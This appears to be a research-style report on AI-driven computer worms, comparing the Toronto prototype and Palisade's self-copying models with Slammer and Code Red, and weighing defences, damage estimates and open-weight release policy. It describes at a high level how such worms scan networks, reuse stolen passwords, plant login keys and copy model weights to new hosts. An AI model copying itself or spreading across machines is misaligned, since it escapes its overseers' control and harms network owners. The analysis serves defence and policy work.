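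The number of model hosts also limits growth. Each of the team's A100 GPUs could answer about three queries at once, and each of its newer GPUs about six. In a company with five such GPUs and a thousand other hosts, the worm could get 15 to 30 answers at a time. Once it had more copies than that, infecting another office computer would give it a new position to attack from but no more reasoning capacity. Growth would then slow from exponential to roughly linear. Slammer's growth was limited in a similar way when its copies ran out of bandwidth.

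On its website, cleverhans, the Toronto team predicts that the limit will loosen as more consumer devices become able to run models, which will give a worm more computing power to use. So far, the cheapest devices can contribute little. The TV boxes in Anthropic's experiment produced 0.39 tokens a second between them.

GPU servers are therefore the most important machines to protect before an outbreak, and the first to check once one begins. With Slammer, defenders had no comparable group of machines to prioritise. If the model is running on another organisation's server, as the Toronto design allows, defenders can block connections to that server but cannot clean it themselves.

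### Recognition

Every copy of Slammer sent the same data to the same port, so one filter could block all of them. The Toronto worm attacked different hosts in different ways, and its copies sometimes changed their own code.

The worm studied by Guan and colleagues was more consistent in its other behaviour than in its attacks. It made connections on unusual ports, added its own login keys to hosts and systematically tried stolen passwords on other machines. They recommend that monitoring systems look for these signs, but warn that they are features of this prototype and not of AI-driven worms in general. Palisade's copies also varied in how they transferred and installed the model, but every successful run ended with a new model running on the target.

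Defenders therefore have to look for suspicious behaviour as well as known malicious data. This is harder to automate than blocking Slammer was, because administrators also log in remotely, copy large files and install software.

### *Internet Quarantine*

In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues measured how much easier a worm is to contain when its copies are identical. They simulated a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable hosts and ten infection attempts a second from each infected host, and compared two ways of blocking it. Address blocking refuses all traffic from hosts known to be infected. Content filtering drops any traffic that matches a known sample of the worm. Some sites had already used content filtering against Code Red, which let them keep their websites open to other visitors.

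The researchers considered a defence completely effective if, in 95% of simulated outbreaks, the worm infected no more than 1% of the vulnerable hosts within 24 hours. They required 95% because a few lucky hits early on can make a worm spread much faster than average. Without any defence, the worm infected 55% of the vulnerable hosts in four hours on average, but more than 80% in the worst 5% of outbreaks.

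Address blocking was completely effective if the system reacted to each infection within 20 minutes. Content filtering allowed two hours.

The 20-minute limit is the point at which *R*₀ equals 1, because an infected host making ten attempts a second finds about one victim every 20 minutes. The outbreak dies out if defenders block each host sooner than that, but they have to do so for every newly infected host. With content filtering, the first sample is enough to block every later copy, so the outbreak is limited to the hosts the worm infects before the filter is ready.

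Faster worms leave defenders much less time. To limit a worm making 100 attempts a second to 10% of vulnerable hosts, address blocking must take effect within three minutes, and content filtering within 18. At 1,000 attempts a second, even content filtering must take effect within two minutes. A worm that fast would initially find about five victims a minute, slightly fewer than Slammer's seven.

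These times assume that every host on the Internet is protected. Moore and colleagues also simulated filters at the edges of organisations' networks and inside large Internet providers. Even with filters on 75% of the customer networks, the Code Red-like worm infected more than a quarter of the vulnerable hosts in a day. Filters at the 40 best-connected providers kept that share below 5%, because most traffic between other networks passes through them.

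Even filters at the 100 best-connected providers could not contain a worm that made 100 attempts a second. It infected at least 18% of the vulnerable hosts, however quickly the providers reacted. The paper attributes this to the 0.3% of paths that the filters did not cover, but that figure counts paths between pairs of networks. Its table shows that the filters missed 1.1% of paths between pairs of vulnerable hosts. An infected host would find about 30 victims an hour without filters, so with 1.1% of paths open it would still find about one every three hours.

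### Which of its conclusions still apply

The rule behind address blocking applies to any worm, because it does not depend on what the worm sends. Defenders have to isolate each infected host, on average, before it infects another. For a worm that doubles every 30 hours, they have 43 hours to do so. For one that matched the pace of Palisade's three-copy run, they would have 54 minutes. People with good monitoring could meet the longer deadline, but the shorter one would probably require automatic isolation.

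Content filtering's advantage over address blocking applies only partly to the Toronto worm. In a footnote, Moore and colleagues point out that if every copy of a worm looked different, each would need its own filter, and content filtering would work no better than address blocking. The Toronto worm's attacks varied, but its copies started from the same program, so filters might recognise parts of that program, though nobody has tested this.

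The conclusion that filters must cover nearly all paths depends partly on how fast the worm spreads. The simulated worms spread so fast that the researchers assumed nobody would clean any hosts in the first 24 hours. With a slow worm, defenders can clean hosts while they block traffic. If a worm has an *R*₀ of 5 when defenders clean hosts but block no paths, blocking 80% of the paths reduces this to 1, provided the worm uses all paths equally.

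The location of the filters matters more. Even if every network in the simulation had filtered traffic at its borders, 0.7% of the paths between vulnerable hosts would have remained open, presumably because both hosts were on the same network. The Toronto worm spread entirely inside one organisation's network, so its attacks would not have passed through an Internet provider's filters, and the organisation would have to block them.

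Early luck would also matter for an AI-driven worm, perhaps more than for Code Red, because each copy makes far fewer attempts. Two outbreaks of the same worm could differ widely, so the outcome of one would be little help in predicting the next.

### Evidence for the main defences

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that separating networks, cancelling stolen credentials, isolating infected hosts and patching would still cut off an AI-driven worm. The only evidence it cites is the Toronto paper, which recommends several of these measures but tests none of them. The table shows what evidence exists for each defence.

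| Defence | Evidence against fixed-exploit worms | Evidence against AI-driven worms |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | Real outbreaks | Estimates from the Toronto results; no direct test |
| Network separation | Theory, simulations and experience | Proposed; the Toronto network had none |
| Credential control | Experience with NotPetya and Mirai | One accidental Toronto run with stolen passwords |
| Monitoring for unexpected model use | Does not apply | Proposed; no measured detection rate |
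| AI that finds flaws first | Not available in 2003 | Tests of finding flaws, but none of stopping a worm |

### Patching

The Live Science headline about the Toronto worm, "You can't patch your way out of it", is right about the 18 hosts without a catalogued flaw, though their owners could still have changed the default passwords, corrected the settings and repaired their own programs. Patches would have protected many of the other hosts.

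A slower worm could also make patching useful during an outbreak. Moore and colleagues ruled out patching in 2003 because developing and testing an update takes days. They assumed that specialists would need at least 24 hours to produce a way to clean infected hosts. That might be soon enough against a worm that takes five days to reach half of a small network. Defenders would still have to find out which of many weaknesses the worm was using, and some of those weaknesses would have no patch.

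Guan and colleagues propose automatically checking whether a flaw is real and whether its patch works. They also suggest forecasting when patches will be ready, so that owners know how long they will be exposed and can decide what to protect by other means.

Household devices are harder to keep patched, because some manufacturers provide no updates. Arntz advises people to buy from manufacturers that do, install the updates and avoid unofficial app stores that promise free streaming. This would also help against existing threats such as the BADBOX 2.0 botnet, in which criminals use captured consumer devices to route other people's traffic through the owners' Internet connections.

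### Separating networks

Every host on the Toronto network could reach every other, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case. They recommend dividing networks into small parts and checking a user's identity and permissions at every request, an approach known as zero trust. If the 33 hosts had been in three groups of 11 with no connections between them, the worm could have infected only the 11 in the group where it started. Real networks need some connections between groups, so the protection depends on how few there are and how well defenders guard them.

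Separating ordinary computers from GPU servers would have an extra benefit against an AI-driven worm, because copies on those computers could not use a model running on the servers. They would need a model host inside their own group or outside the organisation. By contrast, blocking one Slammer-infected computer from connecting to another did not affect its ability to attack the computers it could still reach.

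In 2004, Weaver and colleagues designed equipment that cuts off a machine after a few suspicious connection attempts. It might also help against worms that reason, since the Toronto worm began by scanning the local network, and Air and colleagues list scanning among the signs of an agent that copies itself. But scanning would be only a small part of such a worm's activity, and nobody has tried this equipment against one.

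### Credential control

Changing factory passwords would have stopped Mirai on devices that let users change them. The worm in the Toronto experiment was meant to enter at least three of the 33 hosts with passwords recovered from other machines. Using a different password for every machine would have closed that route.

The best evidence comes from the accidental run in which the worm received a file of administrator passwords and spread much faster than usual. The team did not repeat the run, so the increase in speed is not a precise measurement, but it shows how much damage a worm can do with a few powerful accounts that work on many machines.

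The Toronto worm added its own login keys to hosts, so defenders cleaning up would have had to remove those keys as well as change every password. Otherwise, any copy of the worm they missed could have used the keys to log in again.

### Monitoring for unexpected model use

Checking machines for a running language model is useful only against AI-driven worms, because fixed-exploit worms do not run one. Air and colleagues list unusual GPU activity, newly started model software, large file transfers and scanning as signs of an AI-driven worm. They also note that companies working with AI routinely transfer large models and run models on GPU servers.

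An alarm for every new model server is most useful on machines that rarely run models. It would produce 20 false alarms a day in a company whose staff start 20 model servers daily, but might produce none in an office where nobody runs models. A simple first step would be to list the machines that are supposed to run models and investigate any other machine that starts running one.

Monitoring could also detect infected hosts that are too weak to run a model. The Toronto worm sent hundreds of queries for each host it attacked. A printer or industrial sensor has few legitimate reasons to contact a GPU server repeatedly, so this traffic would be suspicious even if no model weights had been copied to the device. Neither the Toronto nor the Palisade team measured how often monitoring would detect such traffic.

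### Finding flaws before a worm does

Guan and colleagues propose adapting their prototype to search an organisation's own network for weaknesses and help fix them. They cite a study by Lin and colleagues in which an AI system called ARTEMIS outperformed nine of ten professional security testers on a real organisation's network. The study is good evidence that AI can find weaknesses, but ARTEMIS relied on large closed models, and the study does not show whether owners would fix the weaknesses it found.

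The Toronto results suggest that defenders have an advantage here. The worm identified the planted weakness on an average of 31.3 hosts per run but took over only 23.1, mainly because it wrote faulty attack code. Defenders do not need a working attack to fix a weakness. If the owners had used the same model first and fixed every planted weakness it identified, fewer than two of the 33 hosts would have remained vulnerable on average.

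This estimate is optimistic because the worm also reported weaknesses that did not exist. A defender could find nearly as many weaknesses as the worm and still lose time checking false reports. But a defender has the owner's permission, accurate records of the network and as much time before an outbreak as the owner allows.

Owners would then have to make the repairs. In the last week of July 2001, despite a free patch and news warnings, the number of patched hosts in the *Code-Red* survey grew by only 1.5% a day.

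## Estimates of the damage and the dispute over releasing models

Halstead and Righetti made the most detailed estimate of how much AI could add to the damage from worms. They asked how much more harm worms like WannaCry and NotPetya would do if AI helped more people write the kind of exploit those two relied on. They counted economic losses from worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data. They left out worms that only clog networks, as Slammer did, and worms that rewrite their own code as they spread, so their figures do not cover the Toronto worm.

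### Elite exploits

Halstead and Righetti call an exploit "elite" if it meets four conditions:

- it works without the victim clicking, opening or visiting anything
- it lets an attacker run any code on the machine from a distance
- it gives the attacker an administrator's powers or more
- it works on more than 10 million systems

The first two conditions let a worm spread quickly without human help. High privileges let it destroy backups as well as ordinary files, and the last condition gives it many vulnerable machines to infect.

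They consider these exploits the main bottleneck because the rest of a destructive worm is much cheaper. A program that encrypts or wipes a victim's files sells for about $1,000. The NSA reportedly spent nearly a year on the exploit that WannaCry and NotPetya later used. Halstead and Righetti estimate that this work cost $182,000 to $910,000, depending on whether one analyst or five did it. Brokers who supply governments pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit, and that price would collapse if ordinary hackers could write such exploits.

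Elite exploits also rarely appear in real attacks. Google keeps a list of zero-days that attackers have used, and Halstead and Righetti had a Claude model classify them. It classified about four exploits from 2020 to 2024 as elite, and about five from 2025 alone. Most came from states or from companies that sell spyware to them. Nobody outside the project has checked the classifications, and the list cannot include exploits that remain secret.

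The strongest evidence is still the 2017 leak of the NSA's tools, which led to WannaCry, NotPetya and a third worm, EternalRocks. EternalRocks appeared about a month after the leak and used seven of the stolen tools. It had no destructive payload, and its author withdrew it after press coverage.

But although anyone could download the exploit, states released both destructive worms, and WannaCry still contained serious mistakes. The work that remains after obtaining an exploit must therefore be hard too, and Halstead and Righetti accept that it could still stop less skilled hackers. They expect an AI that can write elite exploits to help with that work too, because both tasks depend on general programming ability.

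### The damage model

Halstead and Righetti divide attackers into five classes and estimate two probabilities for each. Capability is the chance that a member could build a destructive worm within a year, and willingness is the chance that at least one member would release such a worm if able to. The table gives their own estimates of willingness beside the median answers from their survey of cybersecurity experts and forecasters.

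| Class of attacker | Estimated number | Willingness: Halstead and Righetti | Willingness: experts | Willingness: forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hackers | about 1 million | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Professional hackers working alone | 10,000 to 100,000 | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Teams of about ten experienced hackers | 100 to 1,000 | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 10 to 50 | 4% | 57% | 18% |
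| The most capable states, such as the US, China and Russia | about 5 | 3% | 35% | 5% |

Multiplying capability by willingness gives *p*, the chance of an attack from that class in a year. The chance of an attack from at least one of the five is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

Adding the five chances would double-count years with attacks from two classes. Two classes with a 10% chance each, for example, have a combined chance of 19%, not 20%. The last step is to multiply the combined chance by the damage one attack would do. A 20% chance of a $10 billion attack means an expected $2 billion a year, but on average the damage would be $10 billion in one year out of five and zero in the others.

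The model counts only the first large attack in a year. Halstead and Righetti did not try to predict whether that attack would frighten owners into patching their machines or inspire imitators.

The attackers most willing to release a destructive worm are currently the least able to build one. Halstead and Righetti estimate that a professional hacker working alone has a 0.1% chance of writing an elite exploit, compared with about 95% for the most capable states. AI would add most to the risk by helping the attackers who are willing to release such a worm to build one.

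The widest disagreement is over teams of experienced hackers. Halstead and Righetti think criminal teams avoid worms because worms attract the police and pay badly. WannaCry's payment addresses received only about $250,000, whereas North Korea stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in one targeted attack. The median forecaster still thought it 90% likely that at least one team would release a destructive worm if it could. The experts' estimate was 60%, but it is weak evidence either way because only four experts answered these questions.

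The model handles the number of attackers poorly because it assumes that all members of a class are equally capable. Suppose AI lets 25% of lone professionals write elite exploits, and 8% of those can do the rest of the work, as Halstead and Righetti estimate for this class. Capability is then 2%, and with willingness at 85%, the chance of an attack is 1.7% a year. The model treats the 2% as a small chance that every lone professional can build the worm. If it instead means that 2% of them can, a class of 10,000 would include 200 people able to build it.

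The danger then depends on how many hackers are willing. If ability and willingness are unrelated, five willing hackers give a 10% chance that at least one is able, and a hundred give 87%. A willingness estimate of 99% fits both cases, because it means only that there is almost certainly at least one willing hacker. In a footnote, Halstead and Righetti say that a separate term for the number of attackers might have been better. Without that term, their figure for the added damage could be much too low. It could also be too high, because they assume that defenders gain nothing from the same AI.

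### How much one worm could cost

Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry did about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion, and that worst-case versions of either could have done about $100 billion. Their upper limit for a worm today is $150 billion, taken from a 2019 scenario by Lloyd's, the London insurance market, in which malware infects tens of millions of computers. Their lower limit is $10 billion in one chapter and $1 billion in another.

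Dollar totals also understate the harm in poorer countries. Ukraine had about three quarters of NotPetya's infections. Its finance minister put the loss at 0.5% of national income, or roughly $560 million, which is about 6% of the worldwide total. A company in a rich country loses more dollars when its computers stop working, but its staff and customers do not necessarily suffer more.

### What the survey found

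Halstead and Righetti ran their survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked cybersecurity experts, chosen mainly because they were easy to reach, and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Eight experts and 13 forecasters answered in July and August 2025. In a second wave in December 2025 and January 2026, 13 forecasters but only four experts answered.

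The respondents had to assume that a study at the end of 2025 had found that AI enabled 25% of lone professional hackers to write elite exploits within three months of full-time work, and that anyone could download the model, which had no safeguards. The table gives median answers from the first wave. The percentages without such AI follow from the reported 3.5-fold and 3-fold increases.

| Estimate for 2026 | Experts, without such AI | Experts, with it | Forecasters, without such AI | Forecasters, with it |
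|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage | about 12% | 41% | about 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all destructive worms | $15 billion | $67 billion | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The model of capability, willingness and damage gives a smaller increase, roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year, partly because it counts only the first attack. Halstead and Righetti conclude that the added damage "would plausibly run to billions of dollars per year".

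One worm in the 17 years from 2009 to 2025, NotPetya, did about $10 billion of damage, which is a rate of about 6% a year. The forecasters' 5% is close to that rate, and the experts' 12% is twice as high. WannaCry and NotPetya together averaged about $650 million of damage a year over the same period, so the starting figures for total damage, $10 billion to $15 billion, are 15 to 23 times that average. Halstead and Righetti call these figures implausible. The increases may still be informative, because someone who overestimates damage in both cases can be right about the ratio.

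With so few experts, one or two different answers could move a median noticeably. Some had commented on drafts of the report, and all received a 16-page summary of the threat before answering. No one can score the main forecasts, because they assume AI that did not exist at the end of 2025. The results are useful only as orders of magnitude, which is how Halstead and Righetti ask people to read them.

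### When AI might reach this level

In the first wave, experts and forecasters also estimated when AI would let a quarter of lone professionals write elite exploits. The report's summary gives 2031 for the median expert and 2029 for the median forecaster, while a later chapter gives 2032 and 2030. Halstead and Righetti now think the forecasts are conservative, because AI systems became much better at writing exploits a few months after the survey ended.

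In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was good at finding flaws in the Firefox browser but produced working exploits for them only twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, produced 181 working exploits. It also wrote exploits for 18 of 21 recently patched flaws in the core of Windows. None of its published exploits meets all four conditions for an elite exploit. The closest gives full remote control of a machine without any action by the user, but it works on FreeBSD, an operating system that Halstead and Righetti estimate has far fewer than 10 million installations.

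The survey's condition depends on what moderately skilled hackers can do with a model they can obtain. Expert teams with very large computing budgets produced the Mythos results, and Anthropic at first gave the model only to about 150 vetted organisations. Halstead and Righetti therefore think AI had not met the condition when they wrote. But they could not rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos, without safeguards, would meet it.

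### Elite exploits or ordinary weaknesses

Guan and colleagues argue instead that most real attacks rely on published flaws, missing patches and careless settings, so a model that can exploit these is dangerous even if it never finds a zero-day. Ari Herbert-Voss, who runs the security company RunSybil, told Goldman that most organisations already have more vulnerabilities than they can realistically fix.

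The two positions do not strictly contradict each other. Halstead and Righetti argue that an elite exploit removes the hardest step in building a destructive worm, but say it is less clear that a worm needs one. Reviewers suggested that a worm might do comparable harm with many weaker exploits, or by changing itself as it spreads. Halstead and Righetti accept that such worms could become possible sooner.

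At NotPetya's cost of about $17,000 per infected machine, a worm would have to infect about 590,000 machines to cause $10 billion of damage. The Toronto worm copied itself to about 20 hosts in a week, starting inside a small network where every host was vulnerable. It would have to repeat that in about 29,000 such networks. An elite exploit works the same way in every organisation that runs the vulnerable software, whereas a worm that relies on ordinary weaknesses has to find a new way into each one. It might manage this, but the Toronto experiment did not test it.

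Several kinds of evidence would help to decide which view is the better guide:

- **Real networks.** Owners could measure what share of their hosts has a weakness that a small open-weight model can exploit. If the share is below 1%, elite exploits matter much more than if it is 20%.
- **A harder laboratory test.** Researchers could repeat the Toronto experiment in isolation with several separate networks, mostly sound hosts and ordinary monitoring. If *R*₀ stayed above 1 and the worm crossed between networks, the focus on elite exploits would be too narrow.
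- **Real outbreaks.** A large worm that spread between organisations through ordinary weaknesses would support the Toronto view. If worms stayed rare while capable open-weight models became common, that would support Halstead and Righetti, although a lack of willing attackers could also explain it.

### Why a provider cannot switch off a downloaded model

A company that hosts a model handles every request to it, so it can refuse a request, close an account or correct a fault for all users at once. A downloaded model runs on someone else's computer without contacting its developer, who never learns what people ask it to do. The developer can take down the public copy and publish a safer version, but the old copies keep working, and their owners can retrain them not to refuse requests.

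Guan and colleagues conclude that even perfect controls at AI companies would not stop a worm that runs its own model. This is true once the worm has the weights, but the developer's decisions still matter because the developer chose which abilities to release.

### What open release gives defenders

Open weights let defenders use a model's full abilities. Criminals and people testing their own networks make much the same requests to find flaws, so a hosted model that refuses criminals will often refuse defenders too. A hospital or bank can also run a downloaded model on its own machines, without sending confidential code to an AI company or waiting for an invitation to a programme for vetted users.

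Researchers also benefit from open-weight models. The Toronto and Palisade teams used them to show what a worm could do, and Anthropic used them for its tests on household devices. If only criminals and AI companies could run such experiments, defenders would know less about the threat.

Security specialists have long published tools that attackers can also use. When they find a flaw, many tell the vendor privately, allow a few months for a patch and then publish the details. The NSA instead kept the flaw later used by WannaCry secret for at least five years, and Microsoft could not release a patch until a month before the NSA's exploit became public. Supporters of openness can cite this as an example of the harm secrecy does. Their opponents can answer that the worms using the exploit appeared only after it was public.

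### Three ways to release a model

Halstead and Righetti asked their respondents to compare unrestricted open release with two alternatives. One was to keep models on company servers, with refusals and protection against attempts to bypass them. The other was to give the unrestricted model to selected defenders (Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three organisations of vetted security testers) four months before publishing the weights.

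The median expert and the median forecaster both thought that either alternative would lower the risk of a $10 billion worm, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Some pointed out that skilled attackers could get round the safeguards or steal the weights, and others noted that publishing the weights after four months would undo much of the benefit.

The result for hosted models depends on respondents' assumption that no open-weight model in 2026 was meaningfully better than the best of August 2024, a level that newer ones have long since passed. Respondents were therefore judging a world in which every developer withheld the weights of its better models. A single company that keeps its model private gains only the time until an open-weight model catches up, which Halstead and Righetti estimate at about six months. That delay could still be valuable if defenders used it well.

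Four months before the weights become public may be enough to fix some flaws. Halstead and Righetti think that 90% of users of common software install a patch within two weeks to three months. If installation takes three months, vendors would have one month to find the flaws and write the patches. Halstead and Righetti consider the longer-term effect uncertain. Vendors can use AI to check software before selling it, which could begin to help six to 12 months after a capable model appears, as new versions replace old ones. But AI may also keep finding flaws in software already in use.

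Early access for a few large companies makes most sense if a damaging worm needs elite exploits, because those companies write much of the software that runs on more than 10 million systems. It would do little about the weaknesses on more than half of the Toronto hosts, because Microsoft cannot change a default password on somebody else's camera or repair a web application that a customer wrote. If ordinary weaknesses are enough for a damaging worm, every organisation needs a capable model to check its own network, and it would be hard to provide such broad access without also giving it to attackers.

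Gary McGraw praised Anthropic's restricted programme because its members had spent millions of dollars finding and fixing flaws. He told Goldman that organisations outside the programme now needed to fix their software too. Many would need help from an open-weight model or a hosted one that allowed such work.

### Testing for self-copying before release

The case for testing a model before release is stronger when its weights will be published, because nobody can recall them afterward. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a model it hosts can still restrict it.

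If a model fails to copy itself to a new machine in a test, that offers limited reassurance, because someone could later connect it to better software than the testers used. Success is also hard to interpret, because the copying is mostly ordinary system administration. A rule against releasing any model that could do it would block many useful ones. A test that also required the model to break into realistic, monitored hosts would be a better measure of the danger.

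Air and colleagues reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both relaxed their rules on self-copying by May 2026. Halstead and Righetti add that Anthropic's 2026 safety policy did not cover hacking, though OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies did. Anthropic restricted Mythos anyway, so a company's written policy does not fully predict what it will do.

Policies that do cover such risks differ in how much harm they address. Halstead and Righetti note that California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, uses a threshold of $1 billion, while OpenAI tracks abilities that could cause more than $100 billion of damage. Another NotPetya would cause about $10 billion of damage, ten times California's threshold and a tenth of OpenAI's. Halstead and Righetti do not say which threshold is right. Righetti has since become OpenAI's head of threat modelling, though he did this work at GovAI.

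Stricter thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI would not have covered the models that copied themselves in Palisade's study, all of which came from Alibaba.
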